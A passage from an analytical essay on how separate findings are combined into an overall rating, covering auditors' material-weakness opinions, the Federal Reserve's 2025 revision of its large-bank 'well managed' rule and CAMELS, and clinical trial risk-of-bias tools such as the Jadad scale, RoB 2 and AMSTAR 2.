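This 76% is weaker evidence than Rice and Weber's figure because it covers opinions for the year the company announced its restatement, and the errors were in earlier years. Some companies may have repaired their controls by then, and Franzel asked whether timing explained the pattern. But she had also heard that auditors find it hard to convince a client of a material weakness when no material misstatement has occurred. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, were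 surprised at how rarely managers identified one in that situation. Severity is supposed to depend on what could go wrong, so if managers accept a material weakness only after an error has appeared, investors lose most of the advance warning.

Auditors also have commercial reasons to avoid calling a finding a material weakness. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, describes a study of 885 offices of 358 American audit firms from 2004 to 2016. The researchers concluded that reporting material weaknesses hurts auditors in the market, because clients at risk of such a finding tend to choose auditors who report fewer. One of the researchers, Stephen Rowe, said many practitioners he spoke to already worried about this kind of retaliation.

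Bargaining is only part of the explanation for under-reporting. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, used the PCAOB's confidential inspection data and found that auditors often fail to identify the relevant controls. An auditor who never identifies the control that should catch a pricing error won't discover that it is missing, so managers have no need to bargain over its severity. The paper links these failures to auditors' incentives and to a lack of expertise in auditing controls. None of these studies measures how often managers talk an auditor out of a material weakness, so it is unclear how much of the under-reporting is due to bargaining and how much to poor audit work.

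Compensating controls are a weak point for both reasons. PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors relied on a manager's review to make up for other deficiencies without properly testing whether the review was precise enough. That can turn a material weakness into a lesser finding without anyone disputing the definition. In the inspectors' reports on the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with deficient work on internal control rose from 16% in 2010 to 36% in 2013. The PCAOB had begun to examine this work more closely in 2010, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the audits got worse.

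The inspections seem to have helped. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors gave more adverse opinions after critical inspections, and to clients that warranted them. Auditors also replaced 33 clean opinions for 2013 with adverse ones, up from 22 for 2011. According to the PCAOB speech, a number of these came during or after an inspection.

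Publishing significant deficiencies could reduce the pressure further. A company that gets its only material weakness downgraded to a significant deficiency now receives a clean opinion and also keeps the problem out of the auditor's public report. If the report listed significant deficiencies, the opinion would still be clean, but investors could see the problem and judge the rating for themselves. However, managers might then also argue over the line between significant deficiencies and lesser ones.

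### What an adverse opinion tells investors

Adverse opinions still help identify companies at higher risk of fraud, despite the under-reporting of weaknesses. Donelson, Ege and McInnis collected about 14,000 opinions on large and mid-sized companies and looked for fraud revealed within the next three years. Fraud disclosures were 80 to 90% more frequent at companies with a material weakness than at the average company, according to Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud*. The real difference between weak and strong controls may be larger, because some companies with clean opinions had weaknesses that nobody reported.

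A clean opinion should reassure investors much less than an adverse one should worry them. Of the 127 fraud cases in the study, 36 followed a report of a material weakness, and the other 91 (72%) came without that warning. Fraud was also rare, so most companies with an adverse opinion had no known fraud. An investor has good reason to read the accounts more carefully after an adverse opinion, but would be unwise to skip that reading because the opinion was clean.

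The handbook adds that some studies associate effective controls with a lower cost of capital, which suggests that investors take notice. This doesn't show that the opinion itself lowers the cost, since well-run companies may have both better controls and cheaper finance.

Adverse opinions can also follow errors instead of predicting them. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that the share of adverse control assessments in the finance industry rose from 9.5% in 2020 to 18.8% in 2021. New regulatory guidance had prompted a wave of restatements by special-purpose acquisition companies, which are shell companies that raise money to buy a private business. The rise was probably due more to the discovery of errors than to worsening controls. Investors who relied on the earlier assessments would have learned of many of these weaknesses only when the accounts needed correcting.

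The SEC may soon greatly reduce the number of companies that need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The requirement now generally starts when a company's publicly held shares are worth $75 million (Mondaq, *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*). In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising this to $2 billion and exempting companies for their first five years of public reporting. The SEC estimates that 80.8% of companies would then be exempt, including those that already are, although they make up only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, 2026). It hopes that lower costs will encourage more companies to list. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress meant the lighter rules for newly listed companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make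 them the permanent default.

Managers at the exempt companies would still have to report any material weakness, but no outside auditor would give an opinion on their ratings, so each company would in effect choose its own grade. In the 2004 and 2005 data, auditors found most of the deficiencies and managers often understated the severity, so many material weaknesses at the exempt companies would probably go unreported. Auditors' opinions are an imperfect safeguard, since they did not flag about two thirds of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample, and they may not be worth their cost at a small company.

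## US bank ratings and whether one weak component should decide

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, graded the largest American banks by a worst-finding rule for seven years, until November 2025. Its examiners rate these banks in three areas. Under the old rule, a bank lost its legal status as "well managed" if one area was deficient, however strong the other two were. Randal Quarles, a former head of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, called this the "ascetic principle", according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). A bank can now keep the status with one deficient area if the deficiency is the less serious of two kinds.

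### Three components and four ratings

The Federal Reserve adopted its rating system for large financial institutions in 2018. The system covers companies that own US banks and have at least $100 billion in assets, and US holding companies of foreign banks with at least $50 billion. In the third quarter of 2025, it covered 36 companies. Examiners rate each company on capital (whether it could absorb heavy losses), liquidity (whether it could find the cash to pay what it owes), and governance and controls (including the board of directors, risk management, internal audit and compliance with the law).

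The Board's final notice on the revision, in the Federal Register (2025), defines four ratings for each component.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Broadly Meets Expectations | Any open issues are unlikely to threaten the company's safety, even under stress. |
| Conditionally Meets Expectations | Material weaknesses may put its safety at risk unless it fixes them promptly in the normal course of business. |
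| Deficient-1 | Deficiencies put its future safety at significant risk, and fixing them would typically take a material change to its business, finances or practices. |
| Deficient-2 | Deficiencies threaten its safety now or have already made it unsafe. |

The line between the second and third ratings depends partly on how hard the weakness is to fix, as well as how much harm it could do. A company that doesn't fix a "conditional" weakness promptly will most likely drop to Deficient-1, so a finding can become more severe just by staying open.

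A well-managed company that meets some other requirements can become a "financial holding company". It may then underwrite and deal in securities, and buy certain financial firms other than banks without asking the Board first. Losing well-managed status can block such purchases and end faster handling of some applications. One commenter on the revision observed that the Board had never revoked a company's standing as a financial holding company. The Board replied that losing well-managed status restricts companies in other ways.

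### One bank under the old and new rules

The two versions of the rule are:

- **Before:** a company was well managed only if it had no Deficient-1 or Deficient-2 rating in any component.
- **After:** a company is well managed if it has at least two ratings of Broadly or Conditionally Meets Expectations and no more than one Deficient-1. A single Deficient-2 still costs it the status.

Suppose a bank has sound liquidity and some weaknesses in its capital planning. Its checks for money laundering no longer work in one large business line, and it will have to rebuild them. Examiners rate it Broadly Meets Expectations for liquidity, Conditionally Meets Expectations for capital and Deficient-1 for governance. Under the old rule, the bank doesn't count as well managed, and the Board presumes that it will take enforcement action. Under the new rule, the bank counts as well managed, and the Board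 decides about enforcement case by case.

The table compares this bank with three others. The averages are based on a scale from 1 (Broadly Meets) to 4 (Deficient-2), although the Federal Reserve doesn't number its ratings.

| Capital | Liquidity | Governance | Average | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally meets | Conditionally meets | Conditionally meets | 2.0 | Well managed | Well managed |
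| Conditionally meets | Broadly meets | Deficient-1 | 2.0 | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Broadly meets | Broadly meets | Deficient-2 | 2.0 | Not well managed | Not well managed |
| Deficient-1 | Broadly meets | Deficient-1 | 2.3 | Not well managed | Not well managed |

The new rule counts deficient components, but a single component with the worst rating can override that count. Like the old rule, it needs only the order of the ratings.

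In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 companies were not well managed. The Board estimated that the new rule would make seven of them well managed if only these three ratings counted. But four of the seven also had an unsatisfactory rating elsewhere, such as at a bank they owned, so only three would gain the status immediately, leaving 14 without it. The Board expects the actual number to be between three and seven, because the ratings influence one another and may change. It made the same revision for insurance groups that own banks, where one of four companies gained the status.

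Under the revision, strong components can offset a weak one, but strengths within a component may not offset a weakness there. One significant deficiency in a single important business line can still be enough for a Deficient-1 in governance, even if the company otherwise meets expectations. Examiners may also count the same deficiency in more than one component. If the invented bank's faulty data systems also made its liquidity planning unreliable, they could rate both governance and liquidity Deficient-1, and the bank would lose its status because of one fault. The second Deficient-1 can now decide the bank's status, which it would not have affected under the old rule. Any method that counts findings can likewise give a different result when one finding is split into two.

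### The Board's reasons

The Board argues that strong components can compensate for a weak one. It says experience since 2018 shows that a company with one Deficient-1 and two acceptable ratings can generally stay safe under stress "due to its overall robustness". That is plausible for some deficiencies. A bank with plenty of capital can absorb the losses from a badly supervised trading desk, so its capital works as a compensating control. Capital does much less to help customers who can't reach their money after a cyberattack, but the new rule treats both cases alike.

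Much of the Board's supporting evidence also concerns capital. In the second quarter of 2025, core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets was on average about 3 percentage points higher at the companies that were not well managed than at the well-managed ones. The Board takes this as a possible sign that the old system didn't match the banks' real condition. One commenter objected that Congress requires separate assessments of whether a bank is well capitalised and whether it is well managed, because strong capital doesn't show competent management. This is a good objection, since examiners would have little reason to give governance ratings that simply followed capital. The Board accepts that the assessments are distinct but maintains that financial strength is relevant to both.

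The Board also wanted to remove an obstacle to growth. Companies that lost well-managed status between 2020 and 2025 grew their assets by an average of about 3.5% in the year before the downgrade and 1.1% in the year after. Companies that kept the status throughout grew by about 6.7% a year, so the downgraded companies were already growing at about half the rate of the others. As the Board acknowledges, the slowdown may have come from the problems behind the downgrade or the work of fixing them. Some commenters added that fast growth isn't always desirable, citing research that links it to a higher likelihood of distress.

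The Board expects the revision to slightly increase risk-taking and to make companies slightly less eager to fix a single Deficient-1. It considers these effects small because supervisors can still demand fixes and a company that falls further, to Deficient-2, would lose its status.

### Michael Barr's dissent

The Board adopted the revision in November 2025 by six votes to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve proposes changes to rating system for large financial institutions*, Barr had also voted against the proposal when the Board issued it in July, and Governor Adriana Kugler had abstained.

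Barr (2025), in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr*, gives an example much like the invented bank, with a "conditional" rating for capital and a Deficient-1 for governance. He points out that such a bank could have serious failings in cybersecurity, internal audit, money-laundering controls and consumer compliance at the same time and still count as well managed. This is possible because the new rule counts deficient components, and a single Deficient-1 in governance can reflect one failing or several.

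Barr also argues that the revision weakens the incentive to fix serious problems, especially since the Board no longer presumes that it will take enforcement action over a Deficient-1 rating. Large banks with known weaknesses could then expand or buy other companies, which would make a later failure more likely and more costly.

Barr's legal objection is based on the Bank Holding Company Act, which requires a well-managed company to have a good overall rating and "at least a satisfactory rating for management, if such a rating is given". He considers governance and controls to be a management rating, so he thinks a company rated Deficient-1 there should lose its well-managed status. The Board replies that the system has no management rating, because all three components assess parts of management. The capital rating, for instance, partly depends on how well managers plan for losses. The Board's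 argument has some merit, but it oddly implies that the Act's separate requirement for management would apply if one component assessed management and not when all three do.

Barr was open to changing the old rule, but he says the Board could have chosen a "more moderate and sensible option", a composite rating in which supervisors judge the company as a whole. The Board had asked for views on a composite and didn't add one because it received no comments in favour.

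Both sides also drew lessons from Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Several commenters said its parent company would have counted as well managed under the new rule. Another complained that supervisors had focused on many minor management issues and failed to deal with the bank's material weaknesses in capital and liquidity. If that is right, the ratings were probably too favorable, and neither version of the rule would have corrected them.

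### CAMELS and the weight of management

The Board defends the revision partly by pointing out that none of its other rating systems lets a single component determine the overall rating. Its main comparison is CAMELS, which US regulators apply to individual banks. The name comes from its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the regulators, introduced the system in 1979 and added market risk sensitivity in 1996.

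Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5, considering the bank's size, complexity and risks. They then assign a composite rating on the same scale, using judgement and a written description of each level rather than an arithmetic average. A bank with a composite of 2 is "fundamentally sound", has moderate weaknesses that its managers are able and willing to correct, and generally has no component rated worse than 3. A bank with five 1s and one 4 would therefore not normally qualify for a 2, despite averaging 1.5, while a bank with a 3 for earnings and 2s elsewhere could. This is a hybrid rule with a soft limit, since "generally" allows exceptions.

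Management has extra influence on the composite rating because examiners must give it "special consideration", though the rating system doesn't specify how much. The regulators' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025, reported in the FFIEC's proposal to revise CAMELS (Federal Register, 2026), suggested that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years.

To count as well managed under the Act, a bank needs a satisfactory management rating as well as a satisfactory composite. A bank with a composite of 2 but a 3 for management fails this test, and its parent company may face restrictions. The Board is therefore right that a bank can have one weak component under CAMELS and still get a satisfactory composite. But the revised system for large institutions is more lenient about well-managed status, because a firm can keep it with a Deficient-1 in governance.

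The FFIEC's proposal, published in May 2026, would remove the instruction to give management special consideration. It would also generally reserve a management rating of 3 or worse for banks whose poor risk management creates "material financial risk", with exceptions for unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard assets and significant breaches of the law. Examiners would no longer consider how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. That seems unwise, because ignoring a known problem is good evidence about how managers will treat the next one.

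Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, thought the proposal did too little about double counting. He said the management rating had historically reflected deficiencies that other components already captured, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). If careless lending lowers both the asset quality and management ratings, one problem counts twice in the composite. But examiners can see careless lending years before the loans go bad, and one commenter on the Federal Reserve's revision called governance lapses leading indicators of larger breakdowns. Waiting for material financial risk would reduce the double counting but give up some of this early warning.

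The proposed threshold changes how severely examiners rate a finding rather than how they combine findings. An examiner could see the same weak controls as before but no longer be able to rate them 3. Much would then depend on the definition of "material financial risk", as it does with material weakness in financial reporting. Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all told the FFIEC the term was legally ambiguous.

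On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced the final version of its CAMELS revision, which keeps the basic structure and concentrates on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. The FFIEC didn't say in the announcement what it had decided about the special consideration for management. It can only recommend the revision to its member agencies. The OCC's examiners will keep using the existing system until the OCC adopts changes itself, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

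### Whether the ratings predict trouble

Several opponents of the Federal Reserve's revision argued that supervisory ratings were already highly predictive of bank failure. They cited agency research suggesting that the ratings predict a bank's future performance better than purely financial measures. The Board summarises these comments in the Federal Register but gives no sample or effect size. The FFIEC concludes more cautiously from academic studies that CAMELS ratings contain important information about banks that isn't readily available from balance sheets and other public sources.

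This supports relying on examiners' judgement, but it doesn't show how to combine the component ratings. A composite could predict failure well because examiners are good at judging the whole bank, even if a fixed rule applied to the same components would do worse. The components also tend to move together, so most banks would get a similar composite whichever sensible rule was used.

The old and new rules for large institutions give different results only for companies with exactly one Deficient-1 and no Deficient-2. There were seven of these in 2025, too few to learn much from. If each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, the chance that none fails in ten years is $0.99^{70}$, or about 49%. If the annual risk is 2%, the chance is still 24%. Ten years without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that these companies were safe.

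Ratings also change what happens to a bank, which makes the Board's appeal to experience less convincing. From 2018 to 2025, a company with one Deficient-1 faced limits on expansion and possible enforcement action. If such companies stayed sound, the restrictions may have been part of the reason, so their record doesn't show how they would have fared without them.

A better test would apply several rules to the past component ratings of many banks and compare how often the banks that passed each rule later got into trouble. CAMELS suits this better because it covers many more banks than the 36 in the large-institution system. Researchers would also need to group the banks by which component was weak. If banks with weak management failed much more often than those with weak earnings, that would be a reason to fail a bank for weak management alone but not for weak earnings alone. Regulators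 would still have to decide how many sound banks they were willing to keep from expanding in order to stop one unsound bank from doing so.

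## Clinical trial appraisal, where total scores were tested against judgements by domain

In 1999, medical researchers ran the kind of test that bank regulators lack. They graded the same 17 clinical trials on 25 different scales to check whether the choice of scale changed the answer to a medical question.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, so that the groups start out alike. Doctors rarely rely on a single trial. A systematic review gathers all the trials of a treatment, and a meta-analysis pools their results into one estimate. Pooling reduces random error but not bias, which Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, define as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless trial would find. If the doctors who check patients for blood clots know who had the new drug, they may read doubtful scans in its favour.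 Pooling ten trials with that fault gives a precise but wrong answer, so reviewers grade the reliability of each trial.

### Scales that add up points

Early scales added points into a total score. *ALK Inhibitors in the Treatment of ALK Positive NSCLC* describes one of them, the Jadad scale. Reviewers give a trial up to two points for randomisation, up to two for blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment) and one for reporting on patients who dropped out. A trial with at least three of the five points counts as high quality.

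A total score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A trial with full marks for randomisation and dropouts has three points, so it counts as high quality even if everybody involved knew who was taking the new drug. Some scales also gave points for things that have little to do with bias. *Quality of studies included* gives the example of calculating in advance how many patients are needed, which affects the precision of a result but doesn't skew it.

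Two such scales can produce entirely different lists of high-quality trials. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on the Efficacy of Puerarin Injection* graded 17 trials of an angina treatment on the Jadad scale and the M scale. Three trials counted as high quality on the Jadad scale and seven on the M scale, with none in both groups. Every trial scored 2 or 3 on one scale and 3 or 4 on the other, so a single point decided each label. Scores like these are still used. *Efficacy and safety of adding immune checkpoint inhibitors to standard chemotherapy*, a meta-analysis of cervical cancer treatments, counted four points or more on a modified Jadad scale as high quality.

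### The same heparin trials on 25 scales

Jüni and colleagues (1999), in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined how such disagreements affect a medical conclusion. Their 17 trials tested whether low-molecular-weight heparin, a newer form of the anti-clotting drug heparin, prevented more deep-vein clots after surgery than the standard form. The researchers used each of the 25 scales to divide the trials into high and low quality, then pooled the results of each group.

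Each result is a relative risk, the risk of a clot with the newer drug divided by the risk with the standard drug. In the "high-quality" trials, the relative risk ranged from 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the scale. A relative risk of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90) means 37% fewer clots with the newer drug, and a hospital might switch drugs on that evidence. A relative risk of 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21) is compatible with no benefit. In the "low-quality" trials, the relative risk ranged from 0.52 to 1.13.

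| Number of scales | Result in "high-quality" trials | Result in "low-quality" trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Newer drug not significantly better | Newer drug better |
| 7 | Newer drug better | No clear benefit |
| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

From the same published results, a reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials would therefore have favoured the newer drug using seven of the scales and found no significant benefit using six others.

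Jüni and colleagues also tested whether features of the trials were associated with the size of the effect. The total scores had no significant association with it. Neither did concealing the next treatment assignment from the staff enrolling patients, or the way dropouts were handled. Only blinding of the people who assessed the outcome was significant, and trials without it exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average. The researchers concluded that reviewers should assess the relevant features individually, because using total scores to identify good trials is problematic.

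This is unusually direct evidence about aggregation because the trials and their results stayed the same while the scoring changed. The researchers could also check the scores against the size of the treatment effect, which did not depend on the scales. The invented audit of two AI developers had no such outside check, so when changing the weights reversed the ranking, nothing showed which ranking was more useful. In the trial appraisals, a scale that combined blinding with a dozen other items could easily obscure blinding, the only item that seemed to matter.

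The scales differed in their items and cut-offs as well as their weights, so the study can't show how much of the variation came from adding up the points. With only 17 trials, the researchers could have missed a modest association with the total scores. The 35% figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1% to 57%. Testing three features also made it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

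Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), who developed one of the scales, also objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* that the comparison used a 1990 list they had later changed. The objection is fair for that scale, but it doesn't explain why so many of the others gave conflicting results.

*Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002), by Balk and colleagues, is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to replace the total with a single decisive item. It tested individual quality measures across a range of medical fields. According to *Quality of studies included*, neither double blinding nor concealed assignment was associated with the treatment effect in its 276 trials. So an item that matters in heparin trials may not matter elsewhere. This is a reason to look at the items separately, but neither study tested whether the worst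 item should set the grade.

### Cochrane's rule for the worst domain

In 2008 Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, introduced its own tool for appraising trials. The tool replaced the term "quality" with "risk of bias", partly because people used "quality" for things that don't distort results. Reviewers use the revised version, RoB 2 (2019), to grade one result at a time, because a trial may measure deaths reliably but pain unreliably. Minozzi (2022) found that many reviews nevertheless gave each trial a single grade.

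RoB 2 has five mandatory domains, set out by Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*.

| Domain | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Staff can foresee the next assignment and steer healthier patients towards the new drug. |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Patients learn that they are in the comparison group and seek extra treatment elsewhere. |
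| Missing outcome data | The sickest patients leave one group, and nobody records what happened to them. |
| Measurement of the outcome | The people who read the scans know which drug each patient received. |
| Selection of the reported result | Researchers measure pain in five ways and publish the most favourable result. |

In each domain, reviewers answer fairly factual questions, such as whether the assignment sequence was random. An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed judgement of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", which reviewers can override if they explain why. The overall grade then follows these rules:

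- **Low risk:** all five domains are low risk.
- **Some concerns:** at least one domain raises some concerns, and none is high risk.
- **High risk:** at least one domain is high risk, or several raise some concerns "in a way that substantially lowers confidence in the result".

RoB 2 uses a worst-finding rule with escalation. Suppose a heparin trial has faultless randomisation and complete records, but the doctors reading the scans know which drug each patient received. The trial could score three points on the Jadad scale and count as high quality. If reviewers using RoB 2 think this knowledge probably influenced the readings, they will judge the measurement domain, and therefore the whole result, to be at high risk of bias.

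The rule suits the problem because bias in any one domain can by itself make a trial's result wrong. Good randomisation can't correct a biased reading of the scans. Two biases could cancel out if one favoured the new drug and the other the old one, but reviewers seldom know their sizes well enough to rely on that.

Higgins and colleagues state that "high risk" must mean the same in every domain. If reviewers think a fault isn't serious enough to make the whole result high risk, they should change the judgement for that domain and justify the change. This is sensible, but it lets a reviewer who likes a trial improve its overall rating by softening one judgement, much as a company can by getting one material weakness downgraded. The escalation clause is also open to argument, because it doesn't specify how many domains with some concerns are enough to make the result high risk.

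### Disagreement between graders

A grade based on the worst domain depends on reviewers agreeing how bad that domain is, and often they don't. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four people independently grade one result from each of 70 trials. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.16 for the overall grade, and across the domains it ranged from 0.04 for one version of the "deviations" domain to 0.45 for randomisation. Each grading took 28 minutes on average, and even people with substantial experience of systematic reviews found the tool demanding.

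The aggregation rule may account for some of the disagreement. Suppose two reviewers grade a sound trial, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly calling any given domain high risk, with all the errors independent. They agree on any one domain 82% of the time. But each has a 41% chance of making at least one such error across five domains, which makes the overall grade high risk. They therefore agree on the overall grade only

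$$0.41^2 + 0.59^2 \approx 52\%$$

of the time.

Total scores tend to be more consistent than grades for individual items because errors on different items partly cancel out. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the grades that different reviews had given the same trials using Cochrane's original tool. Kappa for individual items ranged from −0.04 to 0.82, while the summary score had an intraclass correlation of 0.71. These are different statistics, so the comparison is rough. Consistency alone isn't enough, since reviewers could agree perfectly on a total that has nothing to do with bias.

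Low kappas can also make disagreement look worse than it is when most trials get the same grade. If two reviewers each call 90% of trials high risk, chance alone would have them agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17.$$

So a kappa of 0.16 doesn't mean that reviewers disagree about 84% of the trials.

Graders also disagreed before RoB 2 existed. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, outside reviewers regraded 108 physical therapy trials with the original tool, and kappa for the overall grade was 0.02. Cochrane's reviewers had rated 66 trials high risk, compared with 31 for the outside reviewers. In 45 cases, the outside reviewers chose "unclear" where Cochrane's had chosen "high". RoB 2 has no "unclear" option, but reviewers still have to decide between "some concerns" and "high risk".

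Some teams report much better agreement with RoB 2. Two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.91 in *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*, and another pair reached 0.73 across the domains in *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes*. High agreement is therefore possible, though colleagues on the same review may share habits that an outside reviewer wouldn't.

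### Training and written instructions

One reply to the critics is that graders need more preparation. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* describes a study planned to test whether intensive training and decision rules fixed in advance improve agreement. The research team suspected that these explained why it had achieved better agreement with Cochrane's original tool than most earlier studies.

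Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, tested written instructions for using RoB 2. Four people graded trials of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis, starting with five practice trials. Their agreement on the overall grade was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.15). They then wrote instructions for answering the tool's questions in that review. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and was 0.42 on the other 11. The time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41, although the practice and the writing had taken about 40 hours.

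This is encouraging, but there were only 16 trials, and the graders were also gaining experience. The improvement from −0.15 to 0.11 is the fairer comparison, because the 0.42 comes from different trials than the −0.15.

Written instructions may also make grades consistent within a team but not between teams. Crocker, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, graded 860 results from 113 studies of services that help older people live independently. Cochrane's guidance treats a result as at lower risk of bias if data are available for "nearly all" participants, which the team took to mean no more than 5% missing. They graded results with more than 45% missing as high risk, and in between they considered whether the groups had lost similar numbers of people for similar reasons. Another team could reasonably choose limits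 of 10% and 30%, apply them consistently, and give the same trials different grades. Teams need common instructions if readers are going to compare their grades.

Grading each study also took an average of 358 minutes of staff time, including the work of two reviewers and their meeting to settle differences. Even pairs in which both reviewers had already graded at least 25 studies needed 315 minutes.

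### Too many subjects in the lowest grade

Crocker and colleagues graded 72% of the results as high risk, 28% as some concerns and none as low risk. Sterne and colleagues had expected the revised tool to produce more low-risk grades than the old one. But these trials were hard to do well, since people generally know whether a nurse is visiting them at home.

The team's first reading of the guidance was harsher still. People in these trials often had missing data because they had died or moved into a care home, and this reading made almost every such result high risk, even when just over 5% of participants had died in each group. The team thought this was unreasonable and set the limits described above. So the number of trials in the lowest grade depended heavily on how the team defined severity within one domain, before it applied the worst-domain rule.

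Crowding is often more extreme with AMSTAR 2, a tool for grading systematic reviews rather than the trials in them. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) lists 16 items and treats seven as critical: a protocol written in advance, an adequate literature search, reasons for excluding studies, a proper assessment of bias, suitable statistical methods, attention to bias when interpreting the results, and a check for unpublished studies. Shea and colleagues don't intend the tool to produce a total score. *Exercise and physical activity for fatigue, disease activity and immune-inflammatory outcomes* describes the tool's four grades as based on two separate counts.

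| Confidence in the review | Critical flaws | Non-critical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | None or one |
| Moderate | None | More than one |
| Low | One | Any number |
| Critically low | More than one | Any number |

AMSTAR 2 counts flaws, but no number of strengths can make up for a critical one. A review that fails only one critical item is rated "low", while one that fails all nine non-critical items can still be rated "moderate", although graders may lower it.

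The share of reviews rated critically low, the lowest grade, varies a lot by topic. In *Reporting Bias Is Highly Prevalent in Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, 52 of 57 reviews of a knee ligament operation (91%) were critically low, and the other five were low. *Quality assessment and umbrella review of systematic reviews about dance*, which covers dance for people with Parkinson's disease, rated 38 of 55 reviews (69%) critically low and gave seven the highest grade. In *Procedural interventions for chronic migraine*, only three of 17 reviews (18%) were critically low. In a larger sample of 261 reviews of randomised trials, 230 (88%) were critically low.

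Readers learn little about the differences between subjects when most of them share a grade. *AMSTAR2 scores*, a supplement in a British health research library, gives both a score and a grade for 14 reviews. Thirteen were graded critically low, though their scores ranged from 1 to 11. Such a broad bottom grade also weakens the reward for partial repairs, because a review team with five critical flaws has to fix four of them before its grade improves. The same would be true for an AI developer in the bottom grade of a similar scheme.

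Whether this is a fault in the tool depends on how bad the reviews are. *AMSTAR 2 overall confidence rating* (Lorenz, Matthias and colleagues, 2019) asks in its subtitle whether the tool lacks discriminating capacity or requires high methodological quality. If nearly all reviews have serious flaws, nearly all should get a bad grade, and a wider spread of grades would mislead people.

In the knee reviews, the choice of critical items seems to explain much of the crowding. All but one of the 57 had an adequate literature search, but only 16 had a protocol written in advance. Only five properly listed and justified the studies they had excluded, so that item alone gave the other 52 a critical flaw. Shea and colleagues consider the list important because readers can't judge how the exclusions affected the result without it. That is a good reason to require one, but a missing list makes a review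 harder to check without necessarily making it wrong, so I would treat it as less serious than a biased statistical method.

Some users have changed the thresholds. *AMSTAR2-NNR*, the version for the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations, has six critical questions and allows two non-critical weaknesses in the top grade. It is stricter elsewhere, as a review with one critical flaw and more than two non-critical weaknesses gets the bottom grade. Such changes can spread the grades out, but they also make a "high" mean different things in different versions.

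### Reporting each domain

Publishing the result for each domain is a simpler way to keep the information that an overall grade discards. Sterne and colleagues expect reviews to show the domain judgements next to the overall one, and they encourage reviewers to put their answers and supporting quotations in an appendix. Readers can then see whether a trial is high risk because of one fault or four. If they think the reviewers were too strict about missing data, they can also change that judgement and regrade the trial.

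*Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) argues that RoB 2 has become too complicated and offers a tool with six core items. For most items, reviewers first judge what happened, such as whether patients were unaware of their treatment, and then judge how much bias this caused. A team can give the first step to junior members and the second to more experienced ones. The paper describes no rule for combining the six items into a grade.

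The developers tested the tool on 15 junior reviewers and changed it when people made mistakes. Four of the first five misjudged whether the researchers had analysed all patients in their assigned groups, so the developers dropped this as a core item and covered part of the problem under missing data. Later testers graded the core items correctly. Simpler questions probably improve agreement, but removing the hard ones can leave important faults unassessed, so agreement alone is a poor measure of success.

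Reviewers who leave out the overall grade still need one when they run a meta-analysis, because they have to decide what to do with a trial that has one serious fault. Sterne and colleagues recommend pooling the trials separately by overall grade as a default, so that readers can see whether the treatment looks better in the high-risk trials than in the others. If the results are similar, the grading hardly affects the medical conclusion. Readers can start looking for the reason for any difference in the domain judgements.

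## Restaurant and school inspections, by points and by single failure

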